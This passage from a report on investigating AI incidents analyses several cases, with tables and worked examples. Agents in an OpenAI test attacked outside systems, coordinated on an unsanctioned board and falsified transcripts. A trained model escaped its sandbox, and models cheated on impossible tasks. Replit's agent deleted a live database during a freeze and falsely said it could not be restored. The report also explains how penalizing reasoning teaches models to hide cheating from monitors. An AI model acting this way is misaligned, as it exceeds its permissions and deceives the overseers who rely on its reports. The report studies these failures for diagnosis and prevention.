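OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. In early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although other staff had seen it in May and June. The repair also only blocked the known access routes, so the agents still had the same unsolvable tasks. Some of these agents came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the first message board was in use.

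Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack from outside the company. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. But of 533 agents active there during the attack, they found that more than 90 per cent quickly took part. In their reasoning traces, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task.

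OpenAI identifies several conditions that together produced this behaviour. The evidence for them varies:

| Condition | Evidence | Weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable tasks | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among them | A task that no model has solved may still be possible |
| Rewards for cheating in training | Attempts to probe the surrounding systems earned rewards and became more common during a training run | The rise alone does not prove that the rewards caused it |
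| Persistence | Agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board | They also had more time to come across it |
| Unsanctioned communication | Serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply in training | The overall rate stayed roughly level |
| Missing safeguards | In early experiments, attacks on out-of-scope systems fell to under 1% of their usual rate with the prompt and scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent | Two things changed at once |

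The unsolvable tasks are the possible cause with the strongest evidence. They made up 22 per cent of the test, so on OpenAI's figures an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be mentioned on the message board. OpenAI could test this cause directly by removing those tasks and rerunning the same models in a secure copy of the environment.

### What the agents were looking for

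The two investigations differ on the purpose of the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked and hoped to find details in records of other ExploitGym runs. Many agents had already concluded that their task was impossible, so they had little reason to look for a legitimate solution.

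Much of the agents' work, and the attack that grew out of it, was an attempt to get past a check that did not exist. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of secret data that served as proof of a successful attack. Within hours the agents on the board could produce valid flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never implemented this check.

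An investigator could not explain this behaviour from the scorer's code alone, because under that code the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. Investigators also need to see what the agents had read about the scorer, because the explanation depends on it.

The right repair depends on which explanation is correct. If agents are trying to get solutions, hiding the answer keys better should help. If they are trying to learn how the scorer works, that will not stop them, and the developer should concentrate on removing unsolvable tasks and giving agents an accepted way to report them. The outside team's explanation fits the evidence from the message board better, because it accounts for the agents' efforts to trick the scorer in the days before the attack.

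Its evidence has limits too. The team relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read over 70,000 messages and about 1,300 very long transcripts. It looked mostly at 7 to 13 July and left the earlier training to OpenAI, so the two accounts may partly describe different periods.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the team evaluated. Investigators therefore need records that the agent cannot write to. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings are compatible if those logs are separate from the transcripts, or if the two teams looked at different runs. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents wrote about misleading the automated scorer, but never about misleading people.

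### A simulation of the same incident

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward hacking in training could produce an attack like this one. They trained a model in the class of Anthropic's Opus on 80 real training environments they knew were hackable, then placed it in simulations of recent incidents, including the one at Hugging Face.

The trained model broke out of its isolated environment and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. The trained model appeared well behaved in tests without a clear grader, so it could have passed an ordinary safety test.

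The researchers conclude only tentatively that reward hacking is a plausible risk factor in the real incidents. They are right to be cautious, because comparing a model with its own starting point shows that something in the training caused the change, but the training included honest successes as well as cheats. Comparing it with a second model, trained for just as long on repaired environments, would isolate the effect of the cheating. Jose and Stastny's control does this on a much smaller scale. The simulation also can't establish what happened in OpenAI's models, which were trained differently.

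### Testing for reward hacking

An investigator can begin by comparing the score with an independent measure that training never rewarded and the agent cannot access. For a coding agent, this might be hidden tests or an expert's review. A gap between the two is a warning sign but does not prove cheating, because the agent may have made an honest attempt that handles the visible cases but fails on unusual ones. The investigator can usually tell which happened from the transcripts, since an honest attempt includes work on the problem itself.

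The investigator next repairs the scorer and runs it on the stored attempts, then on new ones. Suppose 90 of 100 stored attempts passed the original scorer and 55 pass the repaired one. The 35 that no longer pass are suspect, though some may be legitimate attempts that fail because the new scorer is stricter. The new attempts show what the agent does without the loophole. If it returns to doing the task properly, the loophole was probably necessary for the reward hacking. If it searches for another loophole, it has a learned tendency that the repair did not remove.

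A third approach uses tasks that no one can solve honestly, so that any success must be a cheat. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built such tasks from two existing sets of programming problems:

1. They took a problem with a written description and a set of tests.
2. They used a language model to change a test so that it contradicted the description. One method altered a single expected answer, and the other added a test that contradicted an existing one.
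3. For the larger software projects, they checked that both the known correct solution and an empty solution failed, and discarded tasks where either passed.
4. They told the agent to follow the description if it conflicted with the tests, and not to edit the tests.
5. They counted every pass as cheating.

GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the software-project tasks with one altered answer, but on only 2.9 per cent of the equivalent short problems. The setting also mattered a great deal:

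| Change | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|
| Strict prompt that told the agent to stop and explain faulty tests, instead of a looser one | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% on short problems with contradictory tests; o3, an older OpenAI model, fell from over 85% to 33% |
| An option to stop and ask for human help | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9% and o3 from 49% to 12% on software projects; Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less |
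| Hidden tests | Successful cheating fell almost to zero, but honest performance also suffered |
| Several attempts with feedback, instead of one | Average cheating rose from 33% to 38%, while honest passes on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83% |

A cheating rate therefore describes a model together with its prompt, tools and task. An investigator using this method after an incident should keep the original prompt and scaffold and change only the task, making it impossible, because a model that rarely cheats under a strict prompt may cheat more often under a loose one. The method measures a tendency, so it can support an explanation of the incident but cannot prove that the agent cheated on that occasion.

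The figures above come from 2025, but newer models still cheat. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

An investigator can also test why a system acted as it did by changing the information it sees. Anthropic did this after its models attacked real companies during security exercises. The models' prompts described an environment without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July 2026 Anthropic suggested that the models had mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise, because their reasoning traces repeatedly described it that way. It later replayed the runs from chosen points with edited evidence. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when the signs of a real system became clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning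 was biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and regrets relying on the model's own account.

These incidents resemble the Hugging Face attack, but Anthropic could not trace them to a single cause in training. Biased reasoning occurred in training transcripts, but it did not become more common as training went on. We would expect it to have done so if the scorer had been rewarding it. An agent that does harm while pursuing a task may therefore not have learned to do so from a faulty reward. The same replay method could test whether the false belief in the OpenAI case helped cause the attack. If agents submit their flags at once and leave other systems alone after learning how the scorer really works, the belief was a cause.

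### How cheating changed a capability estimate

Cheating can also mislead the people who decide whether a model is safe to release. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended mostly on how it counted the attempts in which the model cheated. METR considers an attempt cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids.

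| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest, although both come from the same attempts by the same model. Counting a cheat as a failure may underrate the model, because it might have solved the task honestly if it had tried, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the attempts where the model cheated left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

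METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other test results and the general trend, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Anyone who reports a score after an incident should likewise give the number of suspected cheats and say how they were counted. An undetected cheat would still count as a success in all three rows.

### Evidence of reward hacking

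| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Code and version of the scorer and environment for each attempt | Whether the loophole existed when the scorer graded the attempt |
| Reward log | Whether cheating earned more than honest work, and when it began to |
| Result of running a known correct solution through the scorer | Whether an honest attempt could have passed |
| Tool traces that the agent cannot edit | What the agent did to get its score |
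| Reasoning traces | What the agent may have been trying to do |
| Documents about the scorer that the agent could read | What it may have assumed about the grading |
| Earlier checkpoints and the training prompts | When the behaviour appeared, and under what instructions |

Developers often lack the third record. ExploitGym had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI confirmed after the attack that its models had never solved 198 of them. Repeated failure is weaker evidence that a task is impossible than a check with a known solution. If a correct solution fails, the task or the scorer is broken, and every pass on that task needs an explanation.

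Earlier checkpoints let an investigator work out when the behaviour began. If it is absent at one checkpoint and common at the next, the investigator should be able to use the reward log for that period to find which tasks rewarded it. Without checkpoints, the investigator can only compare the final model with a different model, and any difference could have many causes besides the reward.

Investigators can use tool traces to determine whether the agent edited a test or falsely reported a result, but they need the reward log to find out whether doing so raised its score.

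### Why penalising the reasoning can destroy evidence

Agents often write down their plans to cheat. OpenAI describes the models in the Hugging Face incident as highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the grader. If a monitor reads the reasoning traces in training and deducts points for such plans, a model can avoid the penalty either by stopping cheating or by cheating without writing about it.

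Suppose a task is worth 1 point, and honest attempts succeed 30 per cent of the time while cheating always earns the point. The developer deducts 1 point whenever the monitor flags the reasoning, which happens for 90 per cent of cheats with a written plan and 10 per cent of cheats without one.

| Behaviour | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.3 | 0.3 |
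| Cheating with a written plan | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Cheating without a written plan | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Without the penalty, writing out a plan to cheat doesn't lower the model's reward, so training doesn't discourage it. With the penalty, the model gets three times as much reward for cheating without writing out the plan as it does for honest work. The monitor would then flag fewer plans to cheat, and the developer could mistake this for progress. An investigator reading the reasoning trace after an incident would find no sign of the motive.

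METR credits OpenAI for not training against the reasoning trace, because this reduces the pressure on a model to conceal its intentions. It also found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would notice something worse. If a later model showed much less open misbehaviour, METR might become more concerned, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

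Developers can still use reasoning traces to find faulty tasks and repair the scorer, which lowers the reward for cheating whether or not the model writes about it. They should not rely on the traces alone, even when training has not altered them. Anthropic found that its newer reasoning monitors would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident, because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation and this convinced the monitor too.

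## How investigators tell the five causes apart

At the start of an investigation, the evidence is often a single symptom that several failure modes could explain. Consider an invented case. An online shop lets an AI assistant decide refund requests, and within a week the share of valid requests that it wrongly refuses rises from 4 to 11 per cent. All five causes are plausible:

- Misspecification: the system prompt contains the line "Refuse any refund that the policy does not clearly allow".
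- Drift: the shop re-indexed its retrieval store on Monday, ended a sale on Tuesday and installed a new scaffold on Wednesday.
- Hallucination: some refusals cite a 14-day limit that the shop has never had.
- Bias: most of the complaints are in Spanish.
- Reward hacking: the shop trained the assistant on a score that counts requests closed without help from staff, and a refusal closes a request.

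Each mode has a typical sign, but also a close look-alike that can mislead an investigator who relies on the sign alone.

| Failure mode | Typical sign | Deciding test | Indispensable record | Nearest look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecification | The system follows its instructions and still causes harm | Change only the instruction or objective and run again | The dated specification and a record of what the developer wanted | Reward hacking, where the goal may be sound but the score has a loophole |
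| Drift | Results were acceptable until a certain date | Run the same inputs on the earlier and present systems; if they match, check fresh labels | The earlier system, or its stored answers | An old fault that nobody had noticed |
| Hallucination | A specific claim has no visible source | Check the claim against the context and the facts, then supply any missing text and replay | The assembled context | Drift, where the model faithfully repeats an outdated document |
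| Bias | Complaints come mostly from one group | Compare error rates for similar cases | Decisions and outcomes by group | A gap that relevant differences between cases explain |
| Reward hacking | The score rises and independent measures do not | Repair the scorer and run again | The scorer's code and the reward log | An honest attempt that fails on unusual cases |

### The order of questions

Six questions, asked in this order, save work and prevent some common mistakes:

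1. **Was the context complete and free of attack?** If the model received the wrong text, an investigator can learn little about the model from its answer. Dubois and colleagues make a similar point about capability tests, where faults in the environment can distort the measurement and need attention first. An attack is also urgent because the attacker may still be active.
2. **What changed, and when?** A dated change shortens the list of suspects, and the earlier version gives the investigator something to compare with the present one.
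3. **Did the system follow its instructions?** If it did and still caused harm, the instructions may be wrong. The investigator needs to know this before judging the output, because a false statement may come straight from the system prompt.
4. **Does the evidence support the output?** By this stage the investigator knows which text the model had and whether it was current, and can tell an invented claim from an outdated one.
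5. **Does the harm fall mainly on one group?** This takes many cases, so it usually comes after the study of individual ones. It is worth asking even when another cause already explains the failure, since that cause may affect one group more than others.
6. **Did the behaviour raise a score?** The answer often depends on training records that only the provider has. Almost any behaviour can also look like score-seeking in hindsight, so it helps to exclude simpler explanations first.

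The order is a practical guide, and a later answer can send the investigator back to an earlier question.

Reading some transcripts by hand before starting also helps. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling successes as well as failures, including cases that barely passed and successes that took suspiciously few steps. Without the successes, an investigator can't tell whether a feature of the failures is unusual.

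### How many replays a test takes

Investigators can test a suspected cause by replaying the incident and changing one element at a time. They need enough runs to catch a fault that appears only intermittently. If the fault appears with probability p in each independent run, the chance that it appears in none of n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of runs with the fault | Chance that 20 replays all miss it | Replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once |
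|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost zero | 5 |
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

Twenty clean runs after a repair are weak evidence that it fixed a fault that occurs in 5 per cent of runs, because more than a third of batches of twenty would be clean even without the repair.

Comparing two versions takes more runs than seeing a fault once. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the fault rate from 50 to 10 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an investigator needs about 20 runs of each version. Detecting a fall from 5 to 1 per cent takes about 280 of each. Investigators can therefore save runs by finding recorded inputs on which the fault is common and testing those first. They can then check the result on ordinary inputs.

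For an agent, the investigator also has to restore the files, databases and running programs as they were at the step in question. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely occurred alongside it. They want investigators to freeze the agent's state partway through a run, alter only the history the agent sees, and let the run continue. Investigators might correct an earlier error, or replace the history with harmless text of the same length.

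Investigators can also keep the words of a claim the same but change who appears to have made it. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, models explicitly corrected wrong claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claims appeared to come from a user or tool than when they appeared in the model's own reasoning. An investigator who pastes an agent's earlier reasoning into a new user message may therefore change the behaviour under investigation.

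Restoring a state exactly is difficult because the saved copy can omit something that affects what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, then restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved files had matching hashes but left out the position of the random-number generator that decided when a tool would fail. When the researchers saved that position too, all the differences disappeared.

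The experiment used a fixed program in place of a language model, so it doesn't show how much such differences alter a model's behaviour, but it does show why agreement between replays is not enough. Investigators should first replay the incident without changes and compare it with the original record. They should compare the steps as well as the outcome, because the final grade was the same in every condition.

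Editing the history can also make it inconsistent with the state of the system. For example, if an agent has deleted a file and the investigator removes the deletion from its history, the history will indicate that the file still exists. The investigator then has to restart from a point before the deletion.

### The refund case, step by step

Reviewers at the invented shop check every request from the two weeks and find 2,000 valid ones in each week. The assistant refused 80 of these in the first week and 220 in the second. Chance alone would almost never produce such a rise.

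**Context.** The investigator searches customers' messages and the retrieved documents for hidden instructions, reads a sample and finds no sign of an attack. But many contexts from the second week lack the paragraph of the returns policy that gives customers 30 days. All of these are in Spanish:

| Valid Spanish requests, second week | Number | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Context includes the 30-day paragraph | 200 | 8 (4%) |
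| Context lacks it | 300 | 147 (49%) |

The comparison depends on the requests that the assistant approved, because an investigator who had read only the refusals could not have known whether the missing paragraph was just as common in those requests.

**Changes.** Monday's re-indexing cut the documents into shorter passages. In the Spanish policy, this separated the 30-day limit from the heading "Returns", so the search often failed to find the limit. The two stayed together in the English policy. Wrongful refusals in Spanish jumped on Monday and stayed near 31 per cent all week, so the end of the sale on Tuesday and the new scaffold on Wednesday had no visible effect. The model hash is the same in both weeks, and Spanish speakers made a quarter of the valid requests in each.

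**Instructions.** The assistant followed its prompt when it refused the refund, because the policy, without the 30-day paragraph, did not clearly allow one. But the shop's design document, written in March, says that unclear requests should go to staff. The prompt is misspecified because it contradicts that intention.

The investigator now has two suspected causes and replays the 300 requests with the missing paragraph under every combination of them, keeping the model, settings and scaffold the same.

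| Wrongful refusals among 300 requests | Prompt: refuse unclear requests | Prompt: send unclear requests to staff |
|---|---|---|
| New index | 144 (48%) | 15 (5%) |
| Old index | 13 (4%) | 11 (4%) |

The unchanged replay produces 144 refusals, close to the 147 on record, so the test setup reproduces the fault. Changing either the index or the prompt alone removes nearly all of the excess refusals. An investigator who tested only the index would have correctly blamed drift but missed the misspecification, and one who tested only the prompt would have missed the drift.

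**Support.** Of the 147 refusals, 41 cite the 14-day limit, a hallucination that appears in no version of the policy. These 41 don't explain the rise, because the other 106 refusals contain no such claim, and the false limit almost disappears in replays with the old index. The shop still has to write to the 41 customers because it told them something untrue.

Wrongful refusals rose from 60 to 65 of 1,500 valid requests in English, and from 20 to 155 of 500 in Spanish. To test whether the model itself treats the languages differently, the investigator translates 200 English requests into Spanish and supplies the complete policy with both versions. The assistant refuses 8 in English and 9 in Spanish. The live system was therefore biased against Spanish speakers, but the bias came from the change in retrieval.

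**Score.** In training, the assistant earned one point for approving or refusing a request and nothing for passing it to staff, so it could have learned to refuse unclear requests. To test this, the investigator replays the same 300 requests, with the new index and the original prompt, on a copy of the model saved before this training. The copy refuses 139, compared with 144 for the present model. This rules out a large effect of the training, though a sample of this size could miss a difference of several percentage points. The score did help hide the fault, because the share of requests closed without staff stayed high all week.

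The report lists two contributing causes. The re-indexing removed a necessary paragraph from many Spanish contexts, and a misspecified instruction made the system refuse refunds when that text was missing. The shop restores the old index, which brings refunds back to normal. It also corrects the prompt so that the next time a document is missing, the system will send customers to staff instead of refusing their refunds.

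### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted an app's production (live) database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The app's owner, the technology investor Jason Lemkin, described the event in posts on X. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. According to Lemkin, the agent told him it could not restore the data, but he restored it himself. The agent also wrote that it had panicked when a database query returned nothing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases.

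These public accounts leave most of the possible causes open:

| Possible cause | What the public accounts support | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecification | Lemkin's instruction was clear, but Replit's system prompt may have conflicted with it | The system prompt and the full context |
| Drift | A recent change to the agent is possible, but the accounts do not establish one | Replit's change log and a replay on the earlier version |
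| Hallucination | The claim that the data were lost for good was false, but it came after the deletion and cannot have caused it | The tool results the agent had received about backups |
| Bias | One user's experience cannot establish a difference between groups | Similar sessions with many users |
| Reward hacking | Lemkin also reported invented data and false test results, which would fit, but so would honest mistakes | Reward logs and repeated runs with a repaired scorer |

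The assembled context matters most, because the scaffold may have cut the freeze instruction from a long conversation. The agent could not have followed the instruction if it was missing, but if it was present, the investigator has to explain why the agent acted against it. The agent's remark about panic does not settle the reason, because the model produced it after the event, when Lemkin asked for an explanation.

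The condition with the best evidence is outside the five modes. Nothing in the software stopped the agent from running destructive commands on live data during a freeze. Replit's fix addressed this access, and it would limit the damage whichever of the other causes was responsible.

### Frameworks for sorting causes

Ezell and colleagues have a place for such conditions. Their framework borrows from the study of human error in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain from an organisation's practices to a person's mistake. It divides the causes of an agent incident into three groups:

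| Group | What it covers | Refund case | Possibilities in the Replit case |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt, scaffold | The instruction to refuse unclear requests | A conflicting system prompt, or a scaffold that did not block the command |
| Contextual factors | Task definition, tools, information | The missing 30-day paragraph | Unnecessary access to the live database |
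| Cognitive errors | Observation, understanding, decision-making, action execution | Treating missing text as a reason to refuse | Overlooking the freeze, or misreading the empty query result |

The four kinds of cognitive error follow the order in which an agent handles a task. Ezell and colleagues illustrate them with a coding assistant that adds payments to a website. It may overlook existing code that does part of the job (observation), or fail to realise that a subscription requires repeated billing (understanding). It may choose to build its own form for card details when a safer one is available (decision-making), or leave out the error-handling code (action execution). These labels refer to visible flaws in behaviour and do not imply that an agent thinks like a person.

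Telling the causes apart helps an investigator choose the next test. In the hidden-email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the model may have mistaken the attacker's text for a legitimate request, or recognised it as suspicious and complied anyway. Marking outside text more clearly might fix the first error but not the second. Ezell and colleagues would check the reasoning trace to see which error occurred, but Microsoft has not made it public.

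Most outsiders have only press reports to work with. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) designed a taxonomy for that situation in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*. An annotator records the system's goal, the methods it probably used and the technical failures that could have caused the harm. Knowing the goal and methods narrows down the possible failures, since a face-recognition system and a chatbot fail in different ways. The annotator also marks each entry as known or potential, so readers can tell a documented cause from an informed guess.

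The weakness of this approach is that it can give very different events the same label. Ezell and colleagues cite an example from Paeth and colleagues (2025) of two accidents with the same self-driving vehicle. Unexpected braking triggered one, and in the other, the system misidentified a stop sign. A taxonomy that omits context might classify both as collisions caused by a shift in the data, although an engineer would fix the two faults differently. The Pittaras and McGregor taxonomy is therefore better suited to finding patterns across many public incidents than to deciding what to repair after one.

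### How well automated diagnosis works

An agent's transcript can run to more than a hundred steps, so researchers have tried using language models to find the error. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built the first widely used test of this, Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, three experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. The work took 84 hours in total, and the experts were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first labels.

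The researchers then had GPT-4o search the transcripts in three ways: reading everything at once, reading one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the error. Reading everything at once worked best for finding the responsible agent, with 53.5 per cent accuracy. Reading step by step worked best for finding the decisive step, but with only 14.2 per cent accuracy. Accuracy on the longest transcripts fell close to zero. Across the hand-built system's failures as a whole, however, all three methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, so a developer could use them to decide which component to examine first, even when most individual diagnoses are wrong.

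Newer methods have improved on this by giving the model more structure. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, describe a tool from Microsoft that works in four stages:

1. It converts logs from different systems into one format.
2. It writes checks based on the tools' specifications, any policy document and the run so far.
3. It applies the relevant checks at each step and records every violation with its evidence.
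4. A language model reads the transcript and the violations, then names the first error from which the agent did not recover and assigns it to one of nine categories.

In one example, an agent looks up a product and tells a customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. AgentRx writes a check that counts the options in the tool's result, finds a different number and records the mismatch.

Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx with GPT-5 on 170 failed runs that people had labelled by hand:

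| Source of the runs | Number | Correct step | Correct category |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (retail customer service) | 39 | 43% | 47% |
| Flash (cloud-service incidents) | 42 | 83% | 66% |
| Magentic-One (web and file tasks) | 44 | 36% | 46% |
| Earlier research collections | 45 | 62% | 59% |

These figures somewhat overstate AgentRx's performance, because each is the best result from several settings. The tool also contributed little to the high score on Flash, where runs have a median of three steps and the same model found the correct step 80 per cent of the time without AgentRx's evidence. On τ-bench, where runs are much longer, the evidence raised accuracy from 30 to 43 per cent.

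The tool can also mistake a symptom for the cause. In one Magentic-One run, an agent falsely assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned its work around that file. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety filter, which did block the agent, but only at step 51, long after the run had gone wrong.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most accurate results on Who&When so far. Its method maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces suspicious events backwards and forwards through the map. It found the responsible agent in up to 72.3 per cent of cases and the exact step in up to 52.7 per cent. In the same comparison, AgentRx found the step in 36 to 40 per cent. Deng and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

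Scores are higher when researchers plant the errors. *ReCast* (2026) describes *Who&When Pro* as a set of 12,326 failed runs made from successful ones. Researchers inserted one error into each successful run and kept only the runs that failed as a result, so the cause is known in advance. On a sample of 300, DeFA found the exact step where the error occurred in up to 80.3 per cent of runs, but correctly named the type of error in at most 41 per cent. Investigators need to know both, because the repair depends on the type of error.

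Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found giveaway cues in *Who&When Pro*. In another benchmark, a simple classifier that read one turn at a time matched GPT-4.1 overall, but only because its better results on planted errors offset its worse results on natural ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that failure attribution did not consistently improve with model size.

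All of these tools diagnose one run at a time, which further limits their use in incident response. AgentRx has a category for invented information, which roughly matches hallucination, but none for drift, bias or reward hacking. In the refund case, AgentRx might have caught the false 14-day limit, but it would have needed the previous week's runs to find the drift. It is best to treat an automated diagnosis as a suggestion about where to look, then test it by replay.

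### The objection to a single root cause

Every benchmark that scores a diagnosis as right or wrong needs one correct answer, and many safety researchers doubt that complex accidents have one. Richard Cook, a doctor who studied medical accidents, argued in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that naming a root cause is fundamentally mistaken. Complex systems have many layers of protection, so a serious accident requires several small faults at once. These systems also always contain hidden faults, most of which do no harm on most days.

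The engineer Nancy Leveson adds, in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), that investigators choose where to stop tracing causes. They can always look for an earlier one, but tend to stop at an event that is familiar, easy to fix or convenient to blame. She treats accidents as failures of control and examines why the rules, checks and people that should have kept the system safe did not.

The refund case supports both of them. The faulty instruction had been in the prompt for months without causing much harm before the re-indexing, which would itself have caused little harm with a better instruction. An investigator following Leveson's approach would also examine the shop's release process. If the shop had tested the new index with 40 questions, all in English, that would be a third contributing condition, and adding Spanish questions might prevent a class of future faults.

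Barke and colleagues found at least two failures in 68 per cent of the Magentic-One runs they studied. When several errors are decisive, Zhang and colleagues follow the convention of naming the earliest as the cause. Barke and colleagues disagreed with one of the Who&When labels because the agents had recovered from the marked error and failed later for another reason.

Experts who read the same transcript don't always agree either. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) measured agreement between annotators before they discussed their answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They reached 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step. Barke and colleagues report a higher figure of 0.89 on a similar scale, after giving annotators detailed definitions. Clear rules can therefore produce consistent labels, but those labels can still be wrong if the rules leave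 out a real cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps experts' differing opinions in its benchmark and treats the disagreement as information.

The objection is a good reason to stop looking for one root cause, but investigators can still look for several. The shop could act on its findings because the investigator had used replay to show how much each condition contributed. The engineers would not have known what to change if the investigator had concluded only that many factors were involved.

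A condition belongs in the report if changing it would have prevented or reduced the harm and someone is able to change it. The investigator should state the evidence for each condition, since replaying the incident gives stronger evidence than a coincidence in time. Engineers can then choose repairs by how much harm each would prevent and how soon it can be made. The quickest repair may be to change a condition that nobody would call the root cause, such as an agent's access to a live database.

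## Who can reach the evidence and what the law requires

Several organisations usually each hold part of the evidence about an AI incident, and the one harmed first often holds the least.

### Three levels of access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigations by what the investigator can obtain:

- White-box access covers the model's weights, its training data and the process that produced it. A provider that examines its own model has this.
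- Grey-box access covers the deployment, including logs, system prompts, the retrieval store and tool traces, but not the weights or training data. A company that deploys another company's model usually has this.
- Black-box access covers only inputs, outputs, timing and other behaviour visible from outside. A regulator called in after an incident usually starts here and depends on the provider for anything more.

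In practice, investigators often have access to only some of the evidence. They may have the model's weights but not the training data, or the logs but not the system prompt.

In their hypothetical case of a financial firm's assistant that promotes a fraudulent product, three organisations investigate:

| Investigator | Evidence | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider (white box) | Weights, fine-tuning data and training configuration | Poisoned fine-tuning examples led to the bad advice | High |
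| Firm (grey box) | Prompts, retrieval store, tool traces and logs of policy checks | The suspicious document alone does not reproduce the advice, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
| Regulator (black box) | Transcripts, version strings and a surrogate, which is a substitute model that imitates the original | The harmful behaviour is systematic, but its source could be the model or its inputs | Low |

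The firm then files an incident report that combines its own findings with the provider's and gives a confidence level for each claim. This lets a reader see which conclusions depend on evidence that only the provider has examined.

The confidence levels are judgements about an invented case, and nobody has measured how often investigators at each level get the cause right. "High" seems generous for the provider's finding, because it comes from training-data attribution, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves treat as an indicator rather than proof. Retraining the model without the poisoned examples would be stronger evidence.

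The provider also has an interest in the result, because poisoned data would point to an attacker, while a faulty training objective would point to the provider's own staff. Its good access therefore doesn't make its findings independent, and a regulator should ask for the evidence behind them as well as the conclusion.

### Which failure modes each level can establish

Dehghantanha and Homayoun do not apply their levels to the five failure modes. The table below is an inference from the records each test needs, assuming someone kept them.

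| Failure mode | Black box | Grey box | White box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecification | A conflict between the behaviour and a published rule, but not its source | A faulty system prompt, by changing it and replaying | A faulty training objective or acceptance metric as well |
| Drift | A change in behaviour, if someone stored earlier answers | Changes in the inputs, the right answers or the deployer's own components | Changes in the model and the provider's servers as well |
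| Hallucination | A false statement about the world | Whether the context supported the output, and whether an agent did what it reported | Possible causes inside the model or its training |
| Bias | An effect of a name or other sign of group membership, using paired prompts | Unequal errors in real decisions, if outcomes and group data exist | A faulty label or unrepresentative training data |
| Reward hacking | Suspicious behaviour | Cheating on a test that the deployer controls | Whether training rewarded the cheating |

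Hallucination is the easiest failure mode for an outside investigator to establish, because they can check a claim against the facts without knowing anything about the model. Reward hacking is the hardest to establish because the provider keeps the reward log.

White-box access isn't always enough to explain a biased outcome. The provider of a hiring model may have the weights and training data but no record of whom its customers hired, so the provider and deployer may have to combine their records.

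### What the law requires

Laws can require companies to keep records, report incidents or find causes. Most of the current rules stop short of requiring a cause.

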